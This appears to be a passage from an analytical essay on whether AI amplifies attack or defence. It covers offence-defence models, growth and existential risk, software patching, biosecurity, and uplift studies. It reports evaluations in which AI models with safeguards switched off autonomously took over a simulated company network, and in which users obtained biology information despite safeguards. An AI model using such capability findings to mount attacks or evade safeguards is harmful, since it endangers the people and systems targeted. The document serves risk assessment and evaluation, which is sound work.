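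| Effort on both sides | Simple contest: chance of success | Invasion: divisions that break through | Software: flaws only the attacker knows | Missiles: expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 1% | 4 | 9 | 0.2 |
| × 5 | 1% | 10 | 25 | 1 |
| × 9 | 1% | 4 | 9 | 1.8 |
| × 10 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Throughout each column, AI gives attack and defence the same multiplier. As that multiplier grows without limit, the danger stays the same in the simple contest, disappears for invasions and software, and grows indefinitely for missiles. So we can't predict which of these will happen if we know only that AI amplifies both attack and defence.

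Garfinkel and Dafoe identify conditions that are together enough for attack to gain first and defence later. A defender who fully covers one route of attack must be able to block it, and must eventually have the resources to cover every route. Until then, there must be gaps that an attacker can exploit. When these conditions hold, a modest amount of AI could be more dangerous than a lot of it, which is nearly the reverse of the limit argument.

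The software result also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. In practice programmers add them all the time, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. On the other hand, the model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender.

### How faster growth could make people safer

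Defence also costs money, and rich societies can afford more of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this idea in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) to argue that faster technological progress could lower the total risk of existential catastrophe, even if it raises the risk for a while.

Their first model leaves out policy, so the yearly chance of catastrophe, or hazard rate, depends only on the level of technology. If *X* is the sum of the hazard over all future years, the chance of surviving is *e*^(−*X*). For example, people might have to pass through a stage of technology with a hazard of 0.5% a year before reaching one that is almost perfectly safe. If the dangerous stage lasts 100 years, *X* is 0.5 and the chance of survival is about 61%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance is about 78%.

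This works only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain, however fast technology advances. Stopping doesn't help in this model either, because a society that stays at a dangerous level of technology forever will also end in catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower for a time, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

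Their second model gives a reason to expect the hazard to fall. A planner chooses how much consumption to give up for safety, and the hazard rate is

*k* × *Y*ᵅ × *x*ᵝ

Here *Y* is the level of technology, which also sets the maximum people could consume, *x* is the fraction of that maximum they do consume, and *k* is a constant. Technology makes the world more dangerous if *x* stays the same, but people can make it safer by lowering *x*. A poor society has urgent uses for its money and accepts the risk. As it grows richer, it gains less from another car or holiday and has a more valuable future to protect, so it spends more on safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

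Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with a simulation that begins around 1949. In it, the hazard today is about 0.1% a year and keeps rising for roughly another 25 years before it falls. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise it by only about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the inputs to make the curve easy to see, so these figures aren't forecasts.

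Several assumptions drive the result:

- **Safety is affordable.** If people kept their consumption at today's level and spent all further growth on safety, the hazard would fall. In the formula, this means that *β* is larger than *α*.
- **Extra consumption loses its value quickly.** Each doubling of consumption must add less to wellbeing than the last. Otherwise, people never spend enough on safety, and the chance of long-term survival is zero.
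- **Policy is good.** The planner weighs safety against consumption correctly, though it may care little about the distant future.
- **Progress is balanced.** Everything that affects the hazard speeds up together.

Balanced progress is the most doubtful assumption for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates, and the acceleration cuts the chance of survival to zero. If AI made weapons research ten times as fast and safety research five times as fast, the reassuring result might not apply.

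There are also reasons to doubt that policy will be good. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier version of the model, a commenter objects that fear of being conquered can make a country spend money on dangerous technology however rich it is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion. They also emphasise that their conclusion isn't an argument against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways the rich society in their model becomes safe.

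A year later, in a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) described the safest rate of technological growth as typically positive and possibly high. On that view, growth could still be too fast.

### Dangers that last and dangers of a single step

Whether speed helps depends partly on the type of risk. Some risks, which Bostrom called state risks, continue for as long as a situation lasts. While countries have nuclear weapons ready to launch, every year brings another chance of nuclear war. Other risks come from taking a particular step, such as switching on a new kind of machine for the first time. Bostrom called these step risks, and economists often call them transition risks.

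McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses the distinction to ask whether people should delay superintelligent AI. McAleese guesses that each year of delay would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point, because researchers would have longer to make it safe, while natural dangers such as asteroids would add only about 0.0001%. Delay would be worthwhile if those were the only other dangers, but it would also leave people exposed for longer to engineered plagues and other human-made risks without a superintelligence to help. The figures are rough personal estimates, and McAleese is mainly concerned with AI that has the wrong goals.

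*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares the two types of risk to the dangers of mountaineering. A climber faces some danger for each day spent high on the mountain and some for each stretch climbed. Climbing more slowly adds days but doesn't change the number of stretches.

Suppose, as an invented example, that people will introduce ten technologies, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives, and that existing dangers add 0.2% a year. If the ten arrive over ten years, the risks add up to about 12%. Over 20 years, they add up to 14%, so slowing down raises the total risk. But if people use the extra decade to halve the danger of each new technology, the total is 9%. Gan makes the same point about AI: extra time is valuable only if safety research uses it to improve protection, and nobody has measured how well it does so.

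Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster technological development could raise or lower transition risk. If technology develops twice as fast, each stage takes half as long. If the yearly risk also doubles, the total risk for each stage doesn't change. If the yearly risk quadruples, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, the total doubles. Good policy makes it more likely that speed will reduce the risk, but doesn't guarantee it.

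AI as a force multiplier could create both types of risk. If anybody with a laptop could design a plague, that would be a state risk lasting until defences improved. There would also be a risky transition while attackers had the new tools and defenders were still learning to use them. Faster progress might shorten that transition, but if attackers always adapt first, each new AI system starts another transition before the last one has ended.

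### Speeding up defence on purpose

People can speed up some technologies and slow down others. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to delay dangerous technologies, bring forward protective ones, and pay particular attention to the order in which they arrive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens might reduce the risk of pandemics more than changing the speed of all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of differential development could be quite valuable if transformative AI is close.

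Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related idea in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He called it "d/acc", with the "d" standing for defensive, among other things. Buterin wants people to build technologies that make protecting oneself easier than attacking others, such as better air filters, software that can be mathematically proven secure, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. He prefers defences that don't give one government or company control over everyone else. This matters for existential risk because a surveillance system that could catch every terrorist could also help a dictator stay in power permanently.

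Both proposals have limitations, but they are good replies to the limit argument because they deny that AI must amplify attack more than defence. In the simple contest, if people multiplied defence by 20 while AI multiplied attack by 10, an attack would be half as likely to succeed.

Defensive and offensive technologies can be hard to tell apart. The Australian Treasury lecture points out that better modelling can improve the design of both vaccines and pathogens. Someone who funds such modelling for defence can't prevent others from using it to attack.

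Some attacks may also have no affordable defence. Nielsen observes that attack and defence need not be symmetrical, and that quite simple weapons, such as nuclear bombs, can be very hard to defend against. McAleese adds that physicists had built a hydrogen bomb by the 1950s, but there are still no power stations that run on controlled fusion. Releasing the energy all at once was much easier than releasing it safely. This example is a reason not to assume that enough money will produce a defence in time, though it doesn't show that protective technologies always take longer.

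Finally, inventing a defence protects nobody until people put it to use. Software has recently become a good example of this.

### The rush to patch software

Microsoft fixed 1,093 security flaws in its products on 10 November 2026, as the journalist Brian Krebs reported in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). It had fixed more than 1,400 the month before, but a year earlier it was averaging around 100 a month. Microsoft attributes the increase to AI that helps people find and fix flaws.

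So far, this seems to have gone well for defenders. Greig's *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of attackers using only one of November's 1,093 flaws, and that a researcher had found that flaw with the help of Anthropic's Claude. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026), a small publisher's own count, found that Microsoft disclosed 4.7 times as many flaws in 2026 as in 2025, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited fell from 23 to 21.

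These figures fit the later part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, in which defenders find flaws before attackers can use them. But the figures don't establish that defenders have reached that stage, because nobody knows how many flaws remain and the count leaves out attacks that nobody notices.

In the model, a flaw also becomes harmless once the defender finds it. But the software company still has to write a fix, and then millions of organisations have to install it. A published fix can even help attackers, who can study what changed to work out where the flaw was. A Google report described attackers using AI for this, according to the Associated Press story by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told them that AI isn't quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them.

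Organisations used to protect themselves from faulty fixes by waiting to install them. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, recalls letting fixes "bake in" when he ran technology for the city of Chicago, so that other organisations would find any problems first. He thinks waiting is now too risky for defenders. After AI helped find flaws in PHP, a programming language that most of the world's websites depend on, the US National Security Agency told organisations to install the fixes immediately or go offline. Attackers were using the flaws within days.

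Rushing to install a fix can cause trouble even when it is the right decision. Suppose, for illustration, that a fix has a 2% chance of breaking an organisation's systems if installed today and a 0.5% chance if installed in two weeks. If the chance of an attack during those two weeks is also 0.5%, waiting carries a total risk of about 1%, so it is better to wait. If AI raises the chance of an attack to 5%, waiting carries a risk of about 5.5%, so the organisation should install the fix today. It is then four times as likely to break its own systems as it would have been if it had waited, even if no one ever attacks.

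Something like this may have happened to the National Security Agency. On 17 November, one of its internal networks for classified information went down. The agency said this happened during routine maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed work to fix the PHP flaws, after which some systems did "not come back up".

AI shouldn't be blamed for all the outages that month. Microsoft's email failed, a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, and JPMorgan Chase had delays in its banking services. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, the government and the companies said there was no evidence that these events were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft also said that AI hadn't caused its outage. Goldstein sees the outages as evidence of an older weakness, that companies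 have neglected maintenance for years and reward their engineers for speed.

The outages were also temporary. The owners of even a badly broken computer system usually survive to repair it, and they can often use a backup to restore what they lost.

### Why biology is harder to defend

Biological defence is slower than software defence. A software company can send a fix to a billion devices in a day, but people have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and inject it into one person at a time. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days, but regulators in Britain and the United States didn't authorise the first Covid vaccines until December. AI could speed up vaccine design, but design was already the quickest step.

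A virus could do a great deal of damage in those 11 months. If infections doubled every week, a single case would grow to more than the world's population in 33 weeks, or less than eight months. A real outbreak would slow down before then, but a vaccine could still arrive after most of the harm.

Preparing a biological attack takes time too. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, researchers needed about six months and $100,000 to build horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA they had ordered. But an attacker can work in secret, while vaccine developers can't start on a new disease until somebody notices it.

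Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future research, but their conditions suggest why biology might not follow the pattern of software. Defenders gain the advantage when they can cover every route of attack. A vaccine against one virus covers only one route, and an attacker with a good enough AI might design another virus. There are too many possible pathogens for defenders to find them all first, and looking for them would itself be dangerous.

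General protections are more promising because they don't depend on knowing which pathogen is coming. Clean indoor air and good masks would block many airborne diseases, including new ones, and testing sewage for unfamiliar genetic material could reveal an outbreak early. Leigh recommends several such measures to raise *D*, and others to restrain *A*, such as screening DNA orders and tightening laboratory security.

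AI can help design these protections, but someone has to pay for and install them before an attack. Leigh points out that governments tend to lose interest in preparing for pandemics. They had warnings from SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika before Covid arrived, but many rich countries still didn't have enough masks or tests.

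## How large the measured multiplier is

How much protection people need depends partly on how much AI helps attackers. Researchers have started to measure this help, which they call uplift, by comparing what people achieve with AI to what they achieve without it. The studies cover laboratory biology, hacking and ordinary programming. Most of the gains they report are smaller than fourfold, far below the factors of thousands or millions that the limit argument would need. However, one recent result can't be expressed as a multiple.

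### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set harmless tasks that need some of the same skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

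The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it, but only nine people succeeded in total, so chance could easily have produced the difference. The 95% confidence interval for this multiplier runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

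Other results in the trial look better for AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. AI users were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, having seen how few people had finished, so it's weaker evidence than the main result. But it suggests that mid-2025 models gave beginners a little help, and that the true factor for a typical task was probably below three.

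Between the second week and the eighth, participants who used AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching somebody do it. The models also often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and beginners couldn't always tell.

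The trial had too few successes to rule out a moderate effect. Its designers expected about 19% of people to finish the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants were also given a fully equipped laboratory and the materials they needed, so the trial provides no evidence on whether AI would help people obtain these.

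A trial of this size is even less informative about rare abilities. Suppose one beginner in 10,000 could complete some harder project alone, and AI raised that to one in 100, a hundredfold increase in the number of capable people. In a group of 77 beginners with AI, there would still be a 46% chance that nobody succeeded, in which case the researchers would probably report finding no effect. The people who matter most to the force multiplier argument may be this rare.

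### Planning on a computer

The gains are larger when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. In their main result, people with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

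That figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, a little over threefold. That's a large gain, though people with AI still got most of the problems wrong.

Of the 57 participants, the 47 with a scientific or technical background were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The other ten alternated between the two, so each could serve as their own comparison. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, and a few found some of the test questions online.

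On four of the problem sets, Zhang and colleagues also compared the beginners using AI with experts who had no AI, and the beginners did better on three. This shows that AI can supply some knowledge that used to take years of training. It doesn't show that a beginner with AI could replace an expert in practice, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't consult colleagues.

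AI models working alone often scored higher than beginners using AI, which suggests that the beginners didn't make full use of the models, for instance because they rejected good answers. If so, the models could have provided more uplift than was measured, and the uplift could grow as people learn to use them, even if the models stay the same. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

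*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, suggests based on these results that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That seems likely, but the two studies are hard to compare directly because they used different people, tasks and scoring methods. The review also mentions researchers who think the practical skills of laboratory work are less of a barrier than people assume.

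The evidence has changed quickly. According to the review, the controlled studies that followed a 2023 White House order on AI found limited evidence that general-purpose models helped much more than the internet already did. Zhang and colleagues report that by 2025 Anthropic's own trials had found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. They also note that earlier trials of this type often had only eight to ten participants.

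The review suggests that people with basic university training in biology might gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This only partly fits Amodei's worry, which is about people who have a science degree but no training in biology. Hong and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in their cell-growing task and found no sign that people with more biology experience gained more from AI. But nearly all of their participants were beginners, so they could hardly have detected an advantage for people with real training.

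All of these trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and the models available at the end of 2026 are much more capable. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do. The trials are therefore better evidence about why an AI's knowledge doesn't automatically make its user skilled than about how large the multiplier is today.

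### Breaking into a simulated company

In the best recent measurements of hacking, AI models work without human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that represented a small, weakly defended company, and AISI then built harder ones.

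AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weakness for the models to find. The models had to take control of the best-protected part of a fictional company's network, where the company kept its research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, the oldest of which was GPT-5.6 Sol.

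| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect what an ordinary customer could do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other caveats. The network had automatic protective software but no security team to watch for intruders or try to stop them. It was small and had no real users or cloud services, which most companies rely on. A setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However,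 AISI thinks the models could do better with a larger budget or a human guiding them.

Real attackers may soon have something similar. AISI found in 2025 that models anyone can download and run, with no company to enforce the safeguards, were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones. It later measured a smaller gap, though it doesn't assume that these models will match the most recent jumps in hacking ability as quickly. Defenders can use the same models to test their own networks.

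AISI didn't measure how much the models help a human attacker, so the results aren't uplift in the strict sense, but they do show what a run costs. If a team of human experts charged $20,000 (an invented figure) to break into the same network, the same money would pay for about 119 typical runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. In that case, AI would have multiplied the number of attacks a criminal could afford.

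The table also shows how much the multiplier depends on which models are compared. GPT-6.2 Astra was about 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost about two-fifths as much. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from zero to 100%, which can't be expressed as a multiplier.

The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, with more varied results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on easy challenges in one set rose from 14% to 63%, a factor of 4.5. In a separate set of short tests, GPT-6 Astra's success rate at finding and exploiting software flaws was 100%, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a factor of only 1.18, but it's the largest possible from 85%. The two models were nearly equal at avoiding detection, with success rates of 52% and 51%.

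Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's finding, because "hardened" can describe very different levels of protection. Together, the tests suggest that AI has become far better at some parts of an attack but hardly any better at avoiding detection, which matters much more when the target has a security team.

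### How much extra code reaches users

Programming is a useful check on these results because AI is good at it and companies keep detailed records. It can show how much of a gain on one task remains at the end of a long project, though programming isn't itself a harmful activity.

In June 2025, the head of technology at a medium-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09, so the company reached its target after ten months.

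AI may not have caused all of that increase. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and early adopters were already unusually productive. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption, adjusting for changes that affected everybody in the same month. Their main estimate is that adoption multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. They think the effect on the whole company was a factor of between about 1.5 and 2.09, depending on how much of the general increase also came from AI. Two other statistical methods gave smaller effects of around 15%, but may underestimate a gain that grows over time.

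Gains varied widely around the average. The heaviest users tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. But productive people may use AI more, so high output may partly cause heavy use. Gains were also much smaller in old code than in new. The company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools and had many new projects, so He and colleagues consider their estimate closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

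Output grew much less than spending on AI. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7.

The extra work then had to be reviewed. The company's pull requests tripled, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many to check. The company coped mainly by using AI to review the code AI had written. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and more of those reviews were approvals without any comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, which is some evidence that quality held up, although that measure would miss many defects.

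*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a much larger study, used data on more than 100,000 people on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. Successive generations of tools increased coding activity by a cumulative 40%, 140% and 180%, and the last of these means 2.8 times as much activity. But MIT Sloan reports that developers using the tools started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software.

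The drop from lines of code to releases is even steeper for AI agents that write code alongside the developer. According to IT Brew, these agents increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. They therefore multiplied developers' output by 8.4, 1.65 or 1.2, depending on the measure.

Even released software may have no effect if nobody uses it. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in total usage. Developers with too many apps compete for the same people's attention, as do propagandists with too many posts.

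Randomised experiments support a real but modest gain from older tools. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three company trials covering 4,867 developers and found that an early AI assistant, which suggested how to complete a line of code, raised the number of finished tasks by 26%. The newer studies cover far more capable tools but weren't randomised, so their exact figures are less certain.

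### Why a large gain on one step becomes a small gain overall

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. A person still has to decide what to build, check it and release it, and faster coding doesn't speed up these steps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to AI, developers would raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%, because AI is a poor replacement for the human part of the work.

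Amdahl's law gives a simple version of the same idea. It is named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer would help less than people hoped, because some parts of a program have to run one after another. Suppose a task takes one hour and AI makes a share *f* of it *s* times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − *f* hours, and the faster part now takes *f*/*s* hours. The total gain in speed is therefore

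1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If AI makes half of a task ten times as fast, the whole task becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI does that half instantly, the task still takes half its original time, so the overall speedup cannot exceed 2.

| Share of the task that AI speeds up | Total gain if AI is 10 times as fast | Total gain if AI is 1,000 times as fast | Total gain if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
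| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

If a task is half thinking and half waiting for cells to grow, AI that speeds up only the thinking can at most double the speed of the whole task. That limit applies to a 100-fold improvement and even to the billionfold increase in thinking that Nielsen imagines.

We can apply the formula to software, though only roughly, because Demirer and colleagues measured how much people produced and not how long each step took. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and the total gain was a factor of 1.3, then *f* was about 36%, and even instant coding would have raised releases by only about 56%. An impressive tool could therefore have a modest effect without anybody using it badly.

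Amdahl's law is about time, but a similar cap applies when an attack is limited by its chance of failure, as attacks often are. Suppose an attacker has to plan the attack, make the weapon and release it, with an independent 20% chance of succeeding at each step. The chance of succeeding at all three is 0.8%. If AI made the planning certain to succeed, the total chance would rise fivefold to 4%, and no improvement in planning could raise it more. In general, if a step has a chance *p* of success, improving that step can multiply the total chance by at most 1/*p*.

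This is why the difference between the two biology studies matters. A large gain in planning would add little to the danger if most would-be attackers fail in the laboratory, but a lot if most of them now give up because they can't make a workable plan.

The bottlenecks in a software company also differ from those in a criminal gang. A gang can skip most of the company's checks, so a larger share of its work may be the kind that AI speeds up. But it has to avoid the police and turn stolen data into money, and there may be no quick way to do either. The software studies give us reason not to assume that a gain on one task carries through to the final output, but we can't apply their factor of 1.3 directly to crime.

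### When the cap fails

Amdahl's law treats *f* as fixed, but AI can take over more of the steps, and each one it takes over raises the highest possible gain. If AI goes from doing half of a task to doing 90%, that limit rises from twofold to tenfold. When human review became the bottleneck at the company that He and colleagues studied, the company automated much of it, and the share of changes that received an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

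In the last row of the table, AI does everything and there is no cap left. The Zero Energy test was close to this, since nobody helped the models during the attack. A person still had to choose the target and pay for the run, but those steps take minutes, and one person could do them for many attacks at once. Biology is much further from full automation because somebody has to do the physical work. Machines that automate laboratory work could change that, and Hong and colleagues say their results may not apply once people connect AI to such tools.

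Some steps in an attack take time that no one can shorten. Cells need time to grow, and a virus needs time to spread. These delays limit how fast an attack can happen, but not how much damage it can eventually do.

The cap also fails when AI makes a previously impossible task possible. Amdahl's law compares the time a task takes with and without AI, so it can't be applied if the person could never have finished the task alone. Similarly, a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2% is a doubling, but a rise from zero to 2% can't be expressed as a multiple. In these cases "force multiplier" is the wrong description, because AI has created the ability, even if a person still chooses the goal.

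GPT-6 Astra's success at Zero Energy looks like this kind of change, since GPT-5.6 Sol never managed it. But a model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as about 26%, because ten straight failures would then happen about 5% of the time. So an apparent leap from impossible to certain may be a large but finite improvement.

The biology trial is evidence that AI didn't give beginners an ability they lacked, at least for the work it tested. Five people completed the core tasks with only the internet, so some beginners could already do them without AI, and AI didn't noticeably increase how many could. That might not be true of a harder project.

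Whether AI multiplies an ability or creates one can also depend on whether we look at a group or a person. Suppose five people in a group of 100 could do something without AI, and ten can do it with AI. AI has doubled the group's ability, but it has done so by giving five people an ability they didn't have. If one of those five is the only person in the group who wants to cause harm, a multiplier of two is a very misleading description of AI's effect.

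AI can add more risk by multiplying an ability people already have than by creating a new one. Imagine 1,000 people who each make one attempt to start a deadly epidemic. If AI raises each person's chance of success from 1% to 2%, the expected number of epidemics rises from 10 to 20. If AI raises each chance from zero to one in a million, the expected number rises from zero to 0.001. The second increase has no finite multiplier, but it is only a ten-thousandth the size of the first.

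To know how much danger AI adds, we need the chance of success with AI, the chance without it, and the number of people who would try. The laboratory trial comes closest to measuring both chances, but it used harmless tasks and 2025 models. AISI measured what recent models can do on their own on an undefended network. Neither study estimates how many people would try.
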